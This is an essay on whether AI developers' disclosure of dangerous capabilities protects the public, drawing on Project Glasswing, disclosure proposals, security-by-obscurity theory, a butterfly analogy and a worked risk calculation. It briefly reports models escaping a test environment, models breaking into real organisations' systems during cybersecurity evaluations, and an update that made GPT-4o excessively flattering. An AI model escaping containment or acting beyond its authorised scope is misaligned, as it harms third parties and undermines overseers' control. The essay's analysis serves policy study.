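# Whether AI Developers Protect the Public by Disclosing Dangerous Capabilities

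## The claim that disclosure keeps people safe

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, an American AI developer, announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release generally. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws in other people's software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic let eleven partners and more than 40 other organisations use the model to search for flaws in their own systems, while everyone else got only a description of it. Anthropic named the project after the glasswing butterfly, whose transparent wings help it evade harm, and compared this to the transparency it was advocating.

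Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a few other frontier developers train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They test these models for dangerous capabilities, meaning things a model can do that could cause severe harm if someone misused it or nobody could control it, such as breaking into computer systems or helping to make a biological weapon. They publish some of what they find, and in the United States they do so largely by choice. CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* explains that no broad federal rule requires them to reveal alarming capabilities that have not yet caused concrete harm, though California has begun to legislate. Supporters say disclosure keeps people safe, while critics say it helps attackers or mostly helps the company.

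Disclosure means giving information about a model, a flaw or an incident to the public or to chosen recipients outside the company. Transparency is a developer's regular practice of disclosure. Most of the published information is in system cards and safety frameworks. A system card reports one model's tests, results and safeguards, usually on the day of release. A safety framework is a company's policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a specified level of danger.

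In computer security, a vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. An exploit is working code, or a procedure, that uses the flaw to do harm, and a patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not know about, so no patch exists. Security researchers who find one commonly tell the maker first and the public later, after a patch is released or a fixed deadline passes. This practice is called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, and several proposals for AI borrow from it. It fits AI imperfectly because a dangerous capability has no patch. Even if a developer guards its own model, it remains possible to build others like it.

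### A claim about cause and effect

The claim is that when a developer tells outsiders about a dangerous capability, a flaw or an incident, some of them take action that they would otherwise have taken later or not at all. For the claim to be true, those actions must also prevent more harm than the same information makes possible.

The claim that disclosure keeps people safe differs from the claim that people have a right to know. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, argues both that a company which imposes risks on the public owes the public an account of its precautions and that people who know about a capability can prepare for it. Only the second argument depends on disclosure making people safer. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, a study that California's governor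 requested, treat transparency as a means to an end and say it is often insufficient without some way to verify what companies publish.

The April announcement also shows how easily disclosure can get credit for the effects of other decisions. Anthropic kept the model off the market, gave defenders access to it and told the public, all at once. If no wave of attacks followed, the first two decisions might be enough to explain why.

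The best general account of how disclosure produces results is *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013), which examined laws that force companies to publish facts such as the calories in a restaurant meal. It found that effective laws follow an "action cycle" in which people see the information, understand it and use it in their choices, and the company notices those choices and responds in a way that reduces the risk. Many policies fail at one of these steps. The readers of a system card are often engineers and officials rather than consumers, but disclosure still works only if someone reads the card and someone acts on it.

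### Four routes from a report to a safer public

Disclosure can protect people most directly by helping defenders prepare. These are the people who run or repair whatever a model could attack, such as software makers, electricity companies and biosecurity agencies. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal that draws on interviews with 66 experts, lists possible responses. A government can harden the electricity grid, or press companies that make DNA to order to screen their orders better. A cloud company can refuse to host a model, and the developer can restrict access to it or pause its development. The proposal says that reporting has value only if it leads to action, and that for some newer risks, such as models that deceive people or act on their own, no agency clearly has the job of responding. A sound warning about these risks could therefore go unanswered.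 Sometimes the public is the defender. METR gives the example of photorealistic image generation, where people who know what the models can do will distrust a fake photograph sooner.

Outside checking needs experts who can judge whether a developer's tests measure what the developer thinks they measure. These experts need a fair amount of detail, and the developer has to accept their corrections and change something. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* quotes an independent analyst who read OpenAI's published tests of whether its model o1-preview could help with biological weapons. The analyst could not tell from the multiple-choice questions whether the model met OpenAI's own definition of high risk, and doubted that OpenAI could tell either. The analyst could find this problem only because OpenAI had published the tests. Transformer also suggests that outsiders might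 have spotted that an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, which OpenAI's testing missed, but this is a guess. Bommasani and colleagues point out that companies' terms of service often forbid the research that outside checkers would need to do.

Pressure on the developer requires the most steps of the four routes. Customers, voters, legislators or investors must learn of a danger, probably from the press, care enough to do something that costs the developer money or restricts its freedom, and have the means to do it. The developer must then make the model safer rather than just write a more reassuring report. Bommasani and colleagues expect that if companies publish their safety measures and others verify them, laggards will stand out and firms will compete to be careful. Evidence from other fields is mixed. Weil and colleagues report that some chemical companies cut toxic pollution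 before the public and the press reacted, so the prospect of publicity may have some effect by itself. But *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, a law review article that draws on case studies, finds that disclosure policies often fail to change behaviour, and that the promising ones work through legal mechanisms rather than persuasion or markets. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, add that benchmark scores are unlikely to mean much to investors or policymakers, two of the groups this route depends on.

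Disclosure also lets developers learn from each other. They can look for the fault a rival has reported in their own models, or copy the rival's safeguards. After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped a test environment, for example, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three cases of models breaking into real organisations' systems, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

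Of these routes, only pressure strictly requires telling the general public. Software makers can prepare after a private warning, vetted experts can check tests under a confidentiality agreement, and developers can tell each other about incidents directly. Publishing widely still helps with all of them, since no company knows in advance everyone who should hear a warning or who might spot a mistake. But the case for public disclosure, rather than disclosure in general, depends heavily on pressure, which takes the most steps to make people safer.

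### What developers disclose, and to whom

Much of the argument about disclosure goes wrong because people use the word for sharing quite different kinds of information, such as the fact that a model can find zero-days and the zero-days themselves.

| What the developer gives out | What a defender gains | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| That a capability exists | A reason to prepare, and some time | Knowledge that the goal is within reach |
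| How the developer measured it | A way to check the result | Hints about which tasks the model does well |
| The method itself, such as an exploit or a laboratory procedure | The means to repair a particular flaw | Something to use directly |
| The model's weights, the learned numbers that make it run | A model to study without asking permission | A model to run outside the developer's control |
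| An incident | A fault to look for at home | A technique to copy |

Publishing weights differs from the other items on this list. Bommasani and colleagues warn against confusing it with transparency, because a company can release a model's weights but reveal little about how it tested the model, or publish long test reports on a model that nobody outside the company can download.

The choice of recipient matters as much. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) sets out one division in detail. Developers would tell only governments how they train their models, but would report dangerous capabilities, incidents and safeguards to governments, other developers and independent experts. A developer would receive other developers' reports only if it contributed its own, which gives each company a reason to join and keeps out free riders. *Pre-Deployment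 Information Sharing* (2024) discusses when developers should share early signs of a dangerous capability, and does not include the public among the recipients. It recommends that government AI safety institutes pass such information to one another only if the recipient can guarantee its security.

By contrast, Bommasani and colleagues would often inform the public first, arguing that citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice harm from a technology. They make an exception for specific vulnerabilities, which they would disclose first to the people able to fix them. Anthropic did something similar in April, when it told the public that the flaws existed but withheld details of those not yet patched.

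### The developer's own case

Nine months before that announcement, Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposed legal requirements for only the largest developers. It tentatively suggested thresholds of around $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual spending on research or capital. Each company would publish a safety framework covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms, as well as models that act against their makers' intentions, and certify that it was following the framework. It would also publish a system card when it deployed a model and update the card after any substantial revision. Lying about compliance would become illegal, so existing whistleblower protections would apply.

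The benefits that Anthropic claims for these disclosures come mostly from pressure on companies and legislators. The public and policymakers could tell responsible companies from irresponsible ones, legislators would have evidence on whether to regulate further, and companies could not quietly withdraw disclosures that had been voluntary. Anthropic says much less about defenders who need time to prepare. A system card published at deployment reaches them late, and a model that stays inside the company might never get one, though Anthropic chose to publish one for Mythos Preview. Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Transformer that companies should disclose dangerous capabilities closer to when they notice them.

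The proposal also lets companies redact information from system cards if it could compromise public safety or the model's security. This exception is sensible, and by including it Anthropic concedes that disclosure does not always protect people. Its announcement does not say who would check the redactions.

### Two objections

The first objection is that public warnings also reach attackers. A criminal gang and a hospital's IT department can read the same warning on the same morning, and the hospital has more work to do. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* argues that defenders can finish their countermeasures in time only if attackers do not know that the capability is available or cannot get hold of a system that has it. A public announcement deliberately tells attackers that the capability is available, so defenders must then rely on attackers lacking access. Access spreads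 as thieves copy weights and other developers catch up. Anthropic wrote in April that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate". By the developer's own account, then, defenders got a head start of unknown length, and the announcement may have encouraged others to pursue the same capabilities.

Bommasani and colleagues reply that developers can publish general facts about risks without weakening security, especially where other models have already shown the same risks. Their argument therefore applies much better to the fifth model with a given ability than to the first. They also say that security through obscurity will not work for AI, while METR, which favours disclosure, grants that keeping a capability secret gives some protection. Both could be right over different periods, since a secret that will not last for years might still last long enough for someone to write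 a patch.

Disclosure can also help a company's reputation. The company chooses what to publish and when, and even an honest warning that its model is dangerous also advertises that the model is powerful. In the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026), experts said the warnings could win the two companies political influence and please investors ahead of stock-market listings. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, complained in the same article that talk of threats to humanity draws attention away from existing harms, such as military uses of AI. In Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic ramp up AI warnings as competition heats up*, the academic Gary Marcus dismissed the companies' talk of a slowdown as "pre-IPO marketing". Anthropic replies that it has asked for regulation for years, and OpenAI points out that it paused training of its most advanced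 models.

These critics mostly have speeches and essays in mind, which differ from a system card full of test results. A sharper version of their objection draws on hospital reporting. Weil and colleagues note that when the law makes hospitals report some aspects of patient safety and not others, their efforts to look good may increase the risks that go unreported. An AI developer could likewise work hard on the dangers in its system card and neglect the rest, and a reader who took the card as proof that the model was safe would be worse off than one who had never seen it. A company can help itself and protect the public with the same document, but its motives still matter because they give readers a reason to ask what it left out.

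The two objections are hard to answer together, because redacting dangerous details to keep them from attackers also gives the company a way to hide embarrassing ones.

### What would count as evidence

Research on disclosure in other fields offers limited help. Fraas and Lutter (2016), in *How Effective Are Federally Mandated Information Disclosures?*, found that American agencies seldom base disclosure rules on controlled studies of whether they work. Bommasani and colleagues add that the effects of transparency are diffuse and hard to measure, so failing to find an effect is weaker evidence that none exists than it would be for a drug. Neither a year without incident after an alarming announcement nor a large number of system cards proves much about whether disclosure keeps people safe.

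Dates are the most important evidence of whether disclosure helps defenders prepare. The claim is stronger if a defender can show that it fixed a flaw because of a report, before anyone exploited it, and that it would not otherwise have learned of the flaw in time. Defenders reading the report and changing nothing would be evidence against the claim. To show that disclosure makes outside checking useful, we would need cases where a critic found a mistake and the developer then changed a test or a safeguard. Transformer's account of the o1-preview example includes the criticism but no such change. Anthropic's search of its own records is decent evidence that developers learn from each other's disclosures, because Anthropic says OpenAI's disclosure prompted the search.

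Pressure is much harder to test. Careful companies may publish more because they are careful, so a simple comparison of open and secretive developers could overstate the effect of disclosure. A better study would follow the same companies before and after a new rule or a public scandal, and look at what they did to their models as well as what they wrote about them.

A series of attacks that began after publication and used what the developer had published would be strong evidence that disclosure helps attackers. Without such evidence, researchers can give one group of people the published details and another group only what was already available, then measure how far each group gets toward carrying out an attack.

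## The analogy with the glasswing butterfly

Anthropic explained the project's name in the first footnote of its April announcement. The glasswing butterfly, *Greta oto*, belongs to a group of mostly clear-winged butterflies from the tropical forests of Central and South America. Anthropic wrote that its clear wings let it "hide in plain sight", as the software flaws found by the company's model had done, and also let it evade harm, "like the transparency we're advocating for".

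The glasswing butterfly is a good analogy for software flaws. One flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to encode and decode video, went undetected for 16 years, even though automated testing tools had hit the line of code containing it five million times. The butterfly is harder to defend as an analogy for transparency, because it evades harm when birds fail to see it.

### How the wing disappears

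Butterfly wings usually get their colour from rows of flat, overlapping scales. Pomerantz, Siddique and colleagues (2021) compared clear and opaque patches on the wings of the glasswing, *Greta oto*, in *Developmental, cellular and biochemical basis of transparency in clearwing butterflies*. The clear patches had about 100 scales per square millimetre and the opaque ones more than 350. The scales in the clear patches were also shaped like thin bristles and small forks, which left about 82 per cent of the wing membrane bare, compared with roughly 2 per cent in the opaque patches.

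A bare membrane would still be shiny, because light reflects where it passes abruptly between materials with different refractive indices, a measure of how much each material slows light down. Air has an index of 1 and chitin, the material of insect wings, has an index of 1.56. When light arrives head-on, each surface reflects ((1.56 − 1)/(1.56 + 1))², or about 4.8 per cent, so a membrane with two surfaces reflects roughly 9 per cent. *Methona confusa*, a related butterfly, has see-through wings that reflect strongly because their membrane is smooth.

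*Greta oto* avoids the shine because two layers of tiny bumps cover its membrane. The lower layer consists of regular chitin domes about 77 nanometres high, and the upper layer consists of wax pillars of uneven height, averaging 224 nanometres. The bumps are smaller than the wavelength of visible light, so light passes through a gradually changing mixture of air, wax and chitin with no sharp boundary to reflect it. When Pomerantz and colleagues dissolved the wax, the wing reflected about two and a half times as much light as before. Their simulations put reflection at 8.8 per cent for the bare membrane, 5.8 per cent with the domes alone and 1.9 per cent with both layers. *The role of random nanostructures for the omnidirectional anti-reflection properties*, an earlier study of the same species, reports that reflection stays low even at a viewing angle of 80 degrees, partly because the pillars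 vary randomly in height.

### Whether clear wings protect butterflies from birds

The optics are well understood, but the benefit to the butterfly is less certain. *Transparency reduces predator detection in mimetic clearwing butterflies* (Arias, Mappes and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment with 30 wild great tits caught in Finland. The researchers tested each bird in a cage ten metres square, where they had pinned 20 artificial butterflies to leaves. Each butterfly had a mealworm attached to real wings from one of four Peruvian relatives of *Greta oto*, which ranged from opaque to almost clear. The birds had already learned that all four kinds were food, so they had little reason to ignore a butterfly they had noticed. A trial ended when the bird had eaten ten butterflies or two hours had passed.

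The birds usually attacked the opaque species first and almost never started with the clearest one. Over a whole trial, though, they found about as many clear butterflies as colourful ones. Visitors to a botanical garden in Montpellier searched for similar butterflies along a path. They found more of the opaque ones, but extra searching time helped them most with the clearest species. So clear wings seem to delay discovery more than they prevent it. That delay may be enough to protect a butterfly in a forest, where a bird can give up and hunt for something else.

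Evidence from the butterflies' own forests is weaker. Yeager, Robison and colleagues (2024), in *Imperfections in transparency and mimicry do not increase predation risk*, placed 1,440 models with plastic wings and clay bodies along a trail in Ecuador, where the local birds already know clearwing butterflies. Each model had clear or dark wings, and the team either perched it on a leaf or hung it in the air. Fifty showed signs of attack, and 24 of those attacks appeared to come from birds. The bird attacks alone provided marginal evidence that dark wings were riskier in the air, but the effect disappeared when the team counted every possible attack. In another trial with 1,920 clear-winged models, predators attacked 16, and adding white or pink markings made no detectable difference.

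With so few attacks, the trials could easily have missed a real effect. Yeager and colleagues suggest that experienced birds avoid anything that looks roughly like a clearwing, though they admit the birds may not have recognised clay as food.

### Why a poisonous butterfly might hide

Experienced birds have good reason to avoid glasswings. According to Functional Ecologists' *insect mimicry more than meets the eye* (2021), the butterflies accumulate pyrrolizidine alkaloids, which plants make to defend themselves against herbivores. Glasswings normally get these alkaloids as adults, from nectar and sap.

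*Why has transparency evolved* (McClure, 2019) found that clear-winged species were harder for birds to detect than opaque species, but no less distasteful and possibly more so. So the clear species had not lost their poison and begun hiding instead, even though poisonous animals tend to have bright colours.

Arias and colleagues offer several explanations. Some birds, such as adult kingbirds, tolerate the alkaloids, so a warning would not stop them. Others have not yet learned that the butterflies taste bad and may kill a bright one before they do. Clear wings could also work together with a warning. A bird notices nothing from a distance, but up close it sees the dark borders and white bands that many of these species have kept.

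The clear patches may be part of the warning. *Mimicry can drive convergence in structural and light transmission features* compared poisonous species that share a warning pattern and found that their clear patches look more alike to birds than chance would explain. But species that need to hide in the same light could also evolve similar wings.

### Seeing through a wing and seeing into a company

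Biological evidence modestly supports the claim that clear wings help a butterfly evade harm, but the analogy with disclosure relies on two different meanings of "transparent." Light passes through a transparent wing, so a bird sees the leaf behind it rather than the wing, whereas a transparent company lets outsiders see what it is doing.

Kopp (2011), in *Deception in Biology*, classes camouflage as "denial of information" because it makes an animal too similar to its surroundings for an observer to pick out. On that account, a developer that behaved like a glasswing would keep its dangerous model so inconspicuous that nobody thought to ask about it. The footnote's two comparisons therefore conflict, because hiding in plain sight is the problem with the software flaws and also how the butterfly gets the safety that Anthropic compares to the benefits of openness.

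The butterfly's wings protect the butterfly itself, whereas developers say that disclosure protects other people, such as hospital patients and anyone else who depends on software that a model could attack. The developer may lose sales or face stricter rules as a result. One could defend the analogy by arguing that an open company also protects itself, because critics have less to accuse it of hiding. That may well be true, but it is closer to the sceptics' account of why companies disclose than to Anthropic's.

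### Warning colours

A wasp would have made a better mascot, because a truthful announcement about a dangerous model resembles a wasp's stripes much more than a clear wing. Both the announcement and the stripes give others accurate information about a danger so that they will act differently. The stripes warn predators of the wasp's sting, and Kopp counts them as a signal without deception. This defence, called aposematism, works because predators notice the animal and remember it. Arias and colleagues cite experiments in which predators learned to avoid distasteful prey faster when the prey was more conspicuous. They also cite species in which the more conspicuous animals are more toxic, which makes the colours a reliable guide to the danger.

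How well warning colours work also depends on what the observer already knows. Yeager and colleagues describe earlier experiments on the white stripe found on many clearwings' forewings. The stripe increased attacks by European birds that had never met these butterflies, but reduced attacks by experienced birds in Colombia. System cards are similarly limited for readers to whom benchmark scores mean little.

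The comparison with wasps fails because a wasp's stripes deter predators, while a warning about a dangerous model can attract attackers. A criminal who learns that a model can break into every major operating system has a reason to want it. Predators also often learn what the stripes mean by attacking a wasp and getting stung, and nobody wants the public to learn about attacks on power grids by suffering them. Like the glasswing's clear wings, the wasp's stripes protect the animal that has them.

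Harmless animals can copy a warning, too. Kopp describes moths that look like wasps and gain protection without a sting. Similarly, a developer could exaggerate its model's danger to look important, and readers could not tell from the announcement alone.

A bird's alarm call might be closer to what Anthropic meant, since it warns other birds about a hawk. Unlike the bird, however, an AI developer is warning about a danger it created.

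### Camouflage as an argument for secrecy

Some writers on computer security use camouflage to argue for concealment, which fits the biology better. Miessler (2009), in *Secrecy (Obscurity) is a Valid Security Layer*, considers an armoured tank painted to match its surroundings. The paint makes the tank harder to find without weakening the armour. Miessler defines risk as the probability of an attack multiplied by its impact. Armour lowers the impact and paint lowers the probability, so a sensible army uses both. He agrees that nobody should rely on secrecy alone, and compares doing so to fitting an expensive lock that opens if you jiggle the handle.

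Miessler also ran a small test on his own server. For one weekend it accepted remote logins through port 22, the numbered entry point normally used for them, and through port 24, where few people would look. He recorded more than 18,000 connections to port 22 and five to port 24. Hiding the entry point avoided almost all the automated attacks that try every server on the internet. The test did not include an intruder targeting that particular server.

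Robert Graham, another security expert, objected that scans of the whole internet may already have found services on unusual ports, so attackers could exploit them before a slow defender patched them. In *Disambiguation of Security and Obscurity*, Miessler (2016) replied that few attackers prepare that well and that anything that makes them work harder improves security. His example was an armoured soldier among snipers, who is safer with a cloaking device than in an orange vest. Graham's objection may matter more now, because hiding helps less as searching gets easier, and Anthropic says that AI models have greatly reduced the cost of finding software flaws.

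The tank is also an imperfect guide to disclosure. Its crew knows where it is, but keeping a software flaw secret may hide it from the people who could repair it. The tank also has armour under its paint, while a dangerous capability has no comparable protection behind the secrecy. Miessler's argument works best when a software maker knows about a flaw and needs time to fix it.

Anthropic itself used some camouflage in April, when it published only cryptographic hashes for many unpatched flaws. A hash hides the details of a flaw but lets Anthropic prove later that it already had them.

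### Malik's criticism and a fair reply

The technology writer Om Malik (2026) thought the name Project Glasswing was worse than a loose metaphor, writing in *The Myth, the Mythos and the Man* that "the name performs openness so the structure does not have to." He argued that only organisations Anthropic trusted could use the model, while the name gave everyone else an impression of transparency. He called the company's approach "controlled revelation", in which a speaker selects and orders true statements to give listeners a picture that suits the speaker. He thought the model's name, Mythos, served the same purpose, since a mythos is a story that people accept without checking.

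Malik was right that access was narrow, although Anthropic announced on 6 October 2026 that qualifying security professionals could apply for access to its most capable models at one of three levels. But a developer can limit who uses a model without limiting what people know about it. In April Anthropic also published a system card and technical details of some flaws that software makers had already patched, so outsiders could check some of its claims. Malik's point is stronger for the thousands of flaws that Anthropic said it had found, because readers had to take most of them on trust.

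His reading of the names is less convincing. He leaves out that the footnote compares the butterfly to hidden software flaws, so the name refers to the bugs and implies nothing about the company. His explanation of "Mythos" is a guess about motive. A commenter on his post gave a more ordinary explanation, that it was the next size up from Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, the names of earlier Anthropic models.

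Anthropic mentions the butterfly in a footnote about the project's name and does not offer it as evidence. In the announcement itself, Anthropic argues from what the model had done and how soon other developers might have similar models. The butterfly's clear wings conceal it, and it survives, but neither fact shows whether disclosure is safe or dangerous. The metaphor can mislead only if a reader sees "transparent" next to "evades harm" and assumes that transparency helps companies evade harm too.

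## When publication helps defenders more than attackers

Most of the theory about when publication protects people comes from computer security, and the oldest part concerns military codes. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a good military cipher, as Hall, Mundahl and Park recount in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (2025). One was that the system must not depend on secrecy, so that an enemy could steal it without causing trouble. An army that follows this rule assumes the enemy already has its code machine. The army relies instead on a key, a short secret that it can change at any time.

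Kerckhoffs's principle allows some secrecy, though people sometimes cite it as if it meant that secrecy is useless or that everyone should publish everything. Keys and passwords stay secret, and Hall and colleagues concede that hiding the design of a well-built system can make an attack harder, because the attacker must first work out how the system functions. They object to relying on this. Designers who count on secrecy tend to feel safer than they are, and a design that no outsider has examined tends to keep its mistakes. Hall and colleagues add that a flaw exists whether or not anyone publishes it, so an attacker may find it anyway.

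Outside examination helps defenders only if outsiders actually look. Hall and colleagues cite the security writer Bruce Schneier, who said that open code improves security only if people study it and developers fix it promptly. The flaw in FFmpeg went unnoticed for 16 years, although the code was public the whole time.

Kerckhoffs was writing about systems that protect something, so his principle applies quite well to an AI model's safeguards. A filter that blocks questions about weapons, for example, should work even if attackers know how it operates. The principle is much less useful for deciding whether to announce that a model can find zero-days, because that ability protects nobody by itself.

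### Swire's model

Soldiers have long had the opposite rule, that loose lips sink ships. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), Peter Swire, a law professor who had worked on privacy and computer security in the White House, tried to work out when the soldiers' rule is right and when the cryptographers' is. The two variables in his model are how much disclosure helps attackers, by pointing out a weakness they would otherwise have missed, and how much it helps defenders, by teaching them how to fix the weakness or alerting more of them to it.

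| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: facts that anyone can already look up | Open source: publish |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: keep quiet | Information sharing: tell some people and not others |

News of a dangerous capability usually belongs in the bottom right of this table. These cases are hard to decide because the right answer depends on whether the developer can inform defenders without also informing attackers.

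Swire also explained why secrecy works worse for software than for forts. In an early draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), he imagined a pit covered with leaves on the path to a house. The pit may well catch the first trespasser. But if he survives and tells his friends, they will walk around it. If they post its location online, the pit becomes nearly worthless. The owner can dig more pits or keep moving them, so that each visit is like the first. A hidden camera stays useful longer because a burglar can walk past it many times and learn nothing.

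Every copy of a mass-market program has the same defenses, and they stay the same from one attack to the next. Attackers can probe their own copy as often as they like, at almost no cost, and tell each other what they learn. Swire thought the same was true of firewalls and encryption. He concluded that disclosure tends to help only the attackers in a military setting, where commanders know who the defenders are and can order them to fix problems. He found that it helps defenders more when a system has many users and nobody can order users to act or send a message only to the friendly ones.

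Swire's reasoning applies fairly directly to AI, though he was not writing about it. A model on public sale is like mass-market software. Anyone can try thousands of prompts, so the developer cannot expect to hide the model's capabilities for long. A model that stays inside the company is closer to a military base, because outsiders cannot probe it, so secrecy about it will probably last longer. A developer's methods for spotting criminals among its customers are like the hidden camera, and there is a good case for keeping them secret.

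The paper was poorly received when Swire posted it to a mailing list for people who publish software flaws. One critic, Barry Fitzgerald, whose message appears with Swire's *Response to comments on Security and Obscurity* (2004), thought Swire had exaggerated the disagreement. Fitzgerald wrote that supporters of open software want to see inside programs they receive and use, and have never demanded missile plans. A reviewer on the Shostack + Friends Blog objected that the model depends on how much attackers learn from each attack, which is hard to estimate, and that a defender who guesses too low will make bad decisions. AI probably makes the estimate harder, because how much an attacker can learn in a week keeps changing.

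Swire (2006) later added, in *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, that an organisation's incentive to disclose depends on competition as well as security, and that the two are largely independent. A company might publish something dangerous because doing so helps sales, or hide something harmless because publishing it would help a rival. A developer's decision to publish is therefore weak evidence that publishing was safe.

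### Information hazards

Swire mostly treated disclosure as a single thing that can help attackers or defenders more or less. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) examined which kinds of information cause harm. He defined an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Three of the many types he described matter here.

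A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details needed to carry it out. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to something that people could already have known. Bostrom argues that an attacker cannot investigate all of the countless ways to do harm, so defenders who worry publicly about one of them shorten the search. But trying to suppress a subject can also backfire, because an enemy who notices the attempt may conclude that there is something worth finding.

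A working exploit is a data hazard. The news that a language model can write one is mostly an idea hazard, and a system card that ranks a model's abilities by how alarming they are creates an attention hazard. Redacting the technical details of a dangerous result addresses the data hazard but does little about the other two. That may be enough when the idea has already spread, as it had by 2026, when few criminals needed to be told that AI might help them break into computers. Redaction is less likely to be enough when a developer is the first to announce that a model can do something nobody thought possible, because the announcement itself spreads the idea.

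Bostrom's categories are most useful for checking whether a redaction removes the part of a report that an attacker would want. They don't measure how large each risk is, and Bostrom did not argue that people should hide every fact that could cause harm.

### Why AI misuse may be harder to repair than software

In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse. Many of the arguments that followed came from computer security, where people had defended publishing software flaws for decades. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, thought that AI researchers had adopted that field's conclusions as well. They wrote that publishing a software flaw often favours defence, but that nobody can assume the same of AI research.

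Shevlane and Dafoe listed the factors that determine whether publication helps attackers or defenders more. Publication helps attackers less if they would have discovered the knowledge themselves or heard it from each other anyway, or if they can't understand and use it. It helps defenders more if it leads many more people to work on a solution, and if an effective solution exists and is easy to spread.

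Publication is more likely to help defenders in software, because people can usually rewrite a program and its maker can send the new version to millions of computers overnight. It is less likely to help them in biology, because nobody can rewrite the human body, and a vaccine may take years to develop and then has to reach people one at a time. It is even less likely to help against nuclear weapons, because no cheap and reliable defence against them exists. Physicists accept secrecy about the design of these weapons that programmers would find intolerable.

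AI misuse is often more like biology than software because it exploits people. Phone scams that use cloned voices work because we trust our relatives' voices, and nobody can issue a patch for that. Hacking is a mixed case, because developers can patch each software flaw that a model finds, but those patches don't remove the model's ability to find more.

Hall and colleagues are more optimistic about learning from computer security. They want AI developers to state clearly what their systems do not protect against, to welcome outside scrutiny, and to agree on a process for receiving reports of flaws. In their best example, companies such as AOL and Netflix released supposedly anonymous data about their users, and researchers showed how to identify people in it. Repair was impossible because nobody could recall the data. But organisations seem to have become warier about releasing such data,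 and researchers developed differential privacy, a mathematical way of limiting what published statistics reveal about any one person.

Publishing an attack can protect people even if nobody can fix the thing attacked, as long as they can stop doing whatever made them vulnerable. A bank that learns about cloned voices, for example, can stop accepting a voice as proof of identity. This answers some of Shevlane and Dafoe's fears, but the approach works less well for power grids and human bodies, which people cannot stop using.

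Hall and colleagues also warn against copying security's procedures exactly. An AI model's behaviour depends on its training data, so a flaw may affect many more groups, with conflicting interests, and it may be unclear whom to tell. Publishing the measures that developers use to judge a model also makes those measures easier to game, a problem that Hall and colleagues think has no good parallel in security. But they are writing about the transparency of AI systems in general and spend little time on misuse, so their case is much stronger for publishing how a model works and fails than for publishing what a criminal could do with it.

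### A worked example

A small calculation shows how these factors work against each other. All the numbers in it are illustrative.

Suppose 1,000 organisations use a program with a flaw, and each would lose the same amount in an attack. If the person who finds the flaw says nothing, nobody repairs it, and an attacker rediscovers it with probability r. All 1,000 are then exposed, so the expected number of victims is 1,000 × r. If the finder publishes instead, the probability of an attack rises to a, but by the time it comes only a share u of the organisations are still exposed. The expected number of victims is 1,000 × a × u. Publication does less harm when a × u is smaller than r, or in other words when

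u < r/a.

If r is 0.10 and a is 0.80, the limit is 12.5 per cent, so publication is the better choice only if at least 875 of the 1,000 organisations patch before the attack. Hospital IT staff will know that this is unlikely. If r is 0.50 and a is 0.90, the limit rises to about 56 per cent, and only 445 organisations need to patch in time.

AI can raise both probabilities. It raises r because a flaw that once took a skilled person months to find may now take a model an afternoon, and other people also have access to models. It raises a because a model can turn a published description into a working exploit for someone who could not have written one. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, a study of attacks on software, found that full disclosure already sped up the spread of attacks.

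But the value of a cannot go above 1. If it starts at 0.80, it can grow by only a quarter, while r can grow tenfold from 0.10. On these assumptions, better AI strengthens the case for publishing, because secrecy then achieves little. However, u, the share of organisations still exposed when the attack arrives, can also change. An attacker who needs an hour instead of a month will find far more of them unpatched. If AI speeds up attacks more than it speeds up patching, a higher u could easily cancel the benefit.

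The calculation leaves out several factors. An attacker who uses a secret flaw may go unnoticed for years and do more damage to each victim, which favours publication, but a published flaw attracts many attackers instead of one, which favours secrecy. The organisations that patch last may have the most to lose. Other programmers learn from a published flaw to avoid the same mistake, while attackers learn where to look for similar ones. The calculation also understates the case for secrecy by assuming that nobody ever repairs a secret flaw, when the sensible way to keep one secret is to tell the maker, who can repair it.

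Telling the maker first can lead to fewer victims than either immediate publication or permanent secrecy. If r is again 0.10 and a is 0.80, and immediate publication would leave 30 per cent of organisations exposed, then publishing immediately leads to 240 expected victims, against 100 under permanent secrecy. Suppose the finder instead tells the maker privately and waits for a patch, with a 2 per cent chance that an attacker rediscovers the flaw during the wait and reaches every organisation. That risk adds 20 expected victims. If nobody rediscovers the flaw, the finder publishes when only 5 per cent of organisations are still exposed, which adds about 39, for a total of 59. If AI makes rediscovery five times as likely, however, the wait alone adds 100 expected victims, which is an argument for shorter deadlines.

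All of this assumes that a repair is possible. If it isn't, u stays at 1, and publication does less harm than silence only if it makes an attack less likely. In this simple model, then, publishing an unrepairable danger can at best break even, and only when the attackers would have attacked anyway.

### Toxic molecules and redesigned toxins

Chemistry and biology are a good test of this conclusion, because repair there is often slow or impossible.

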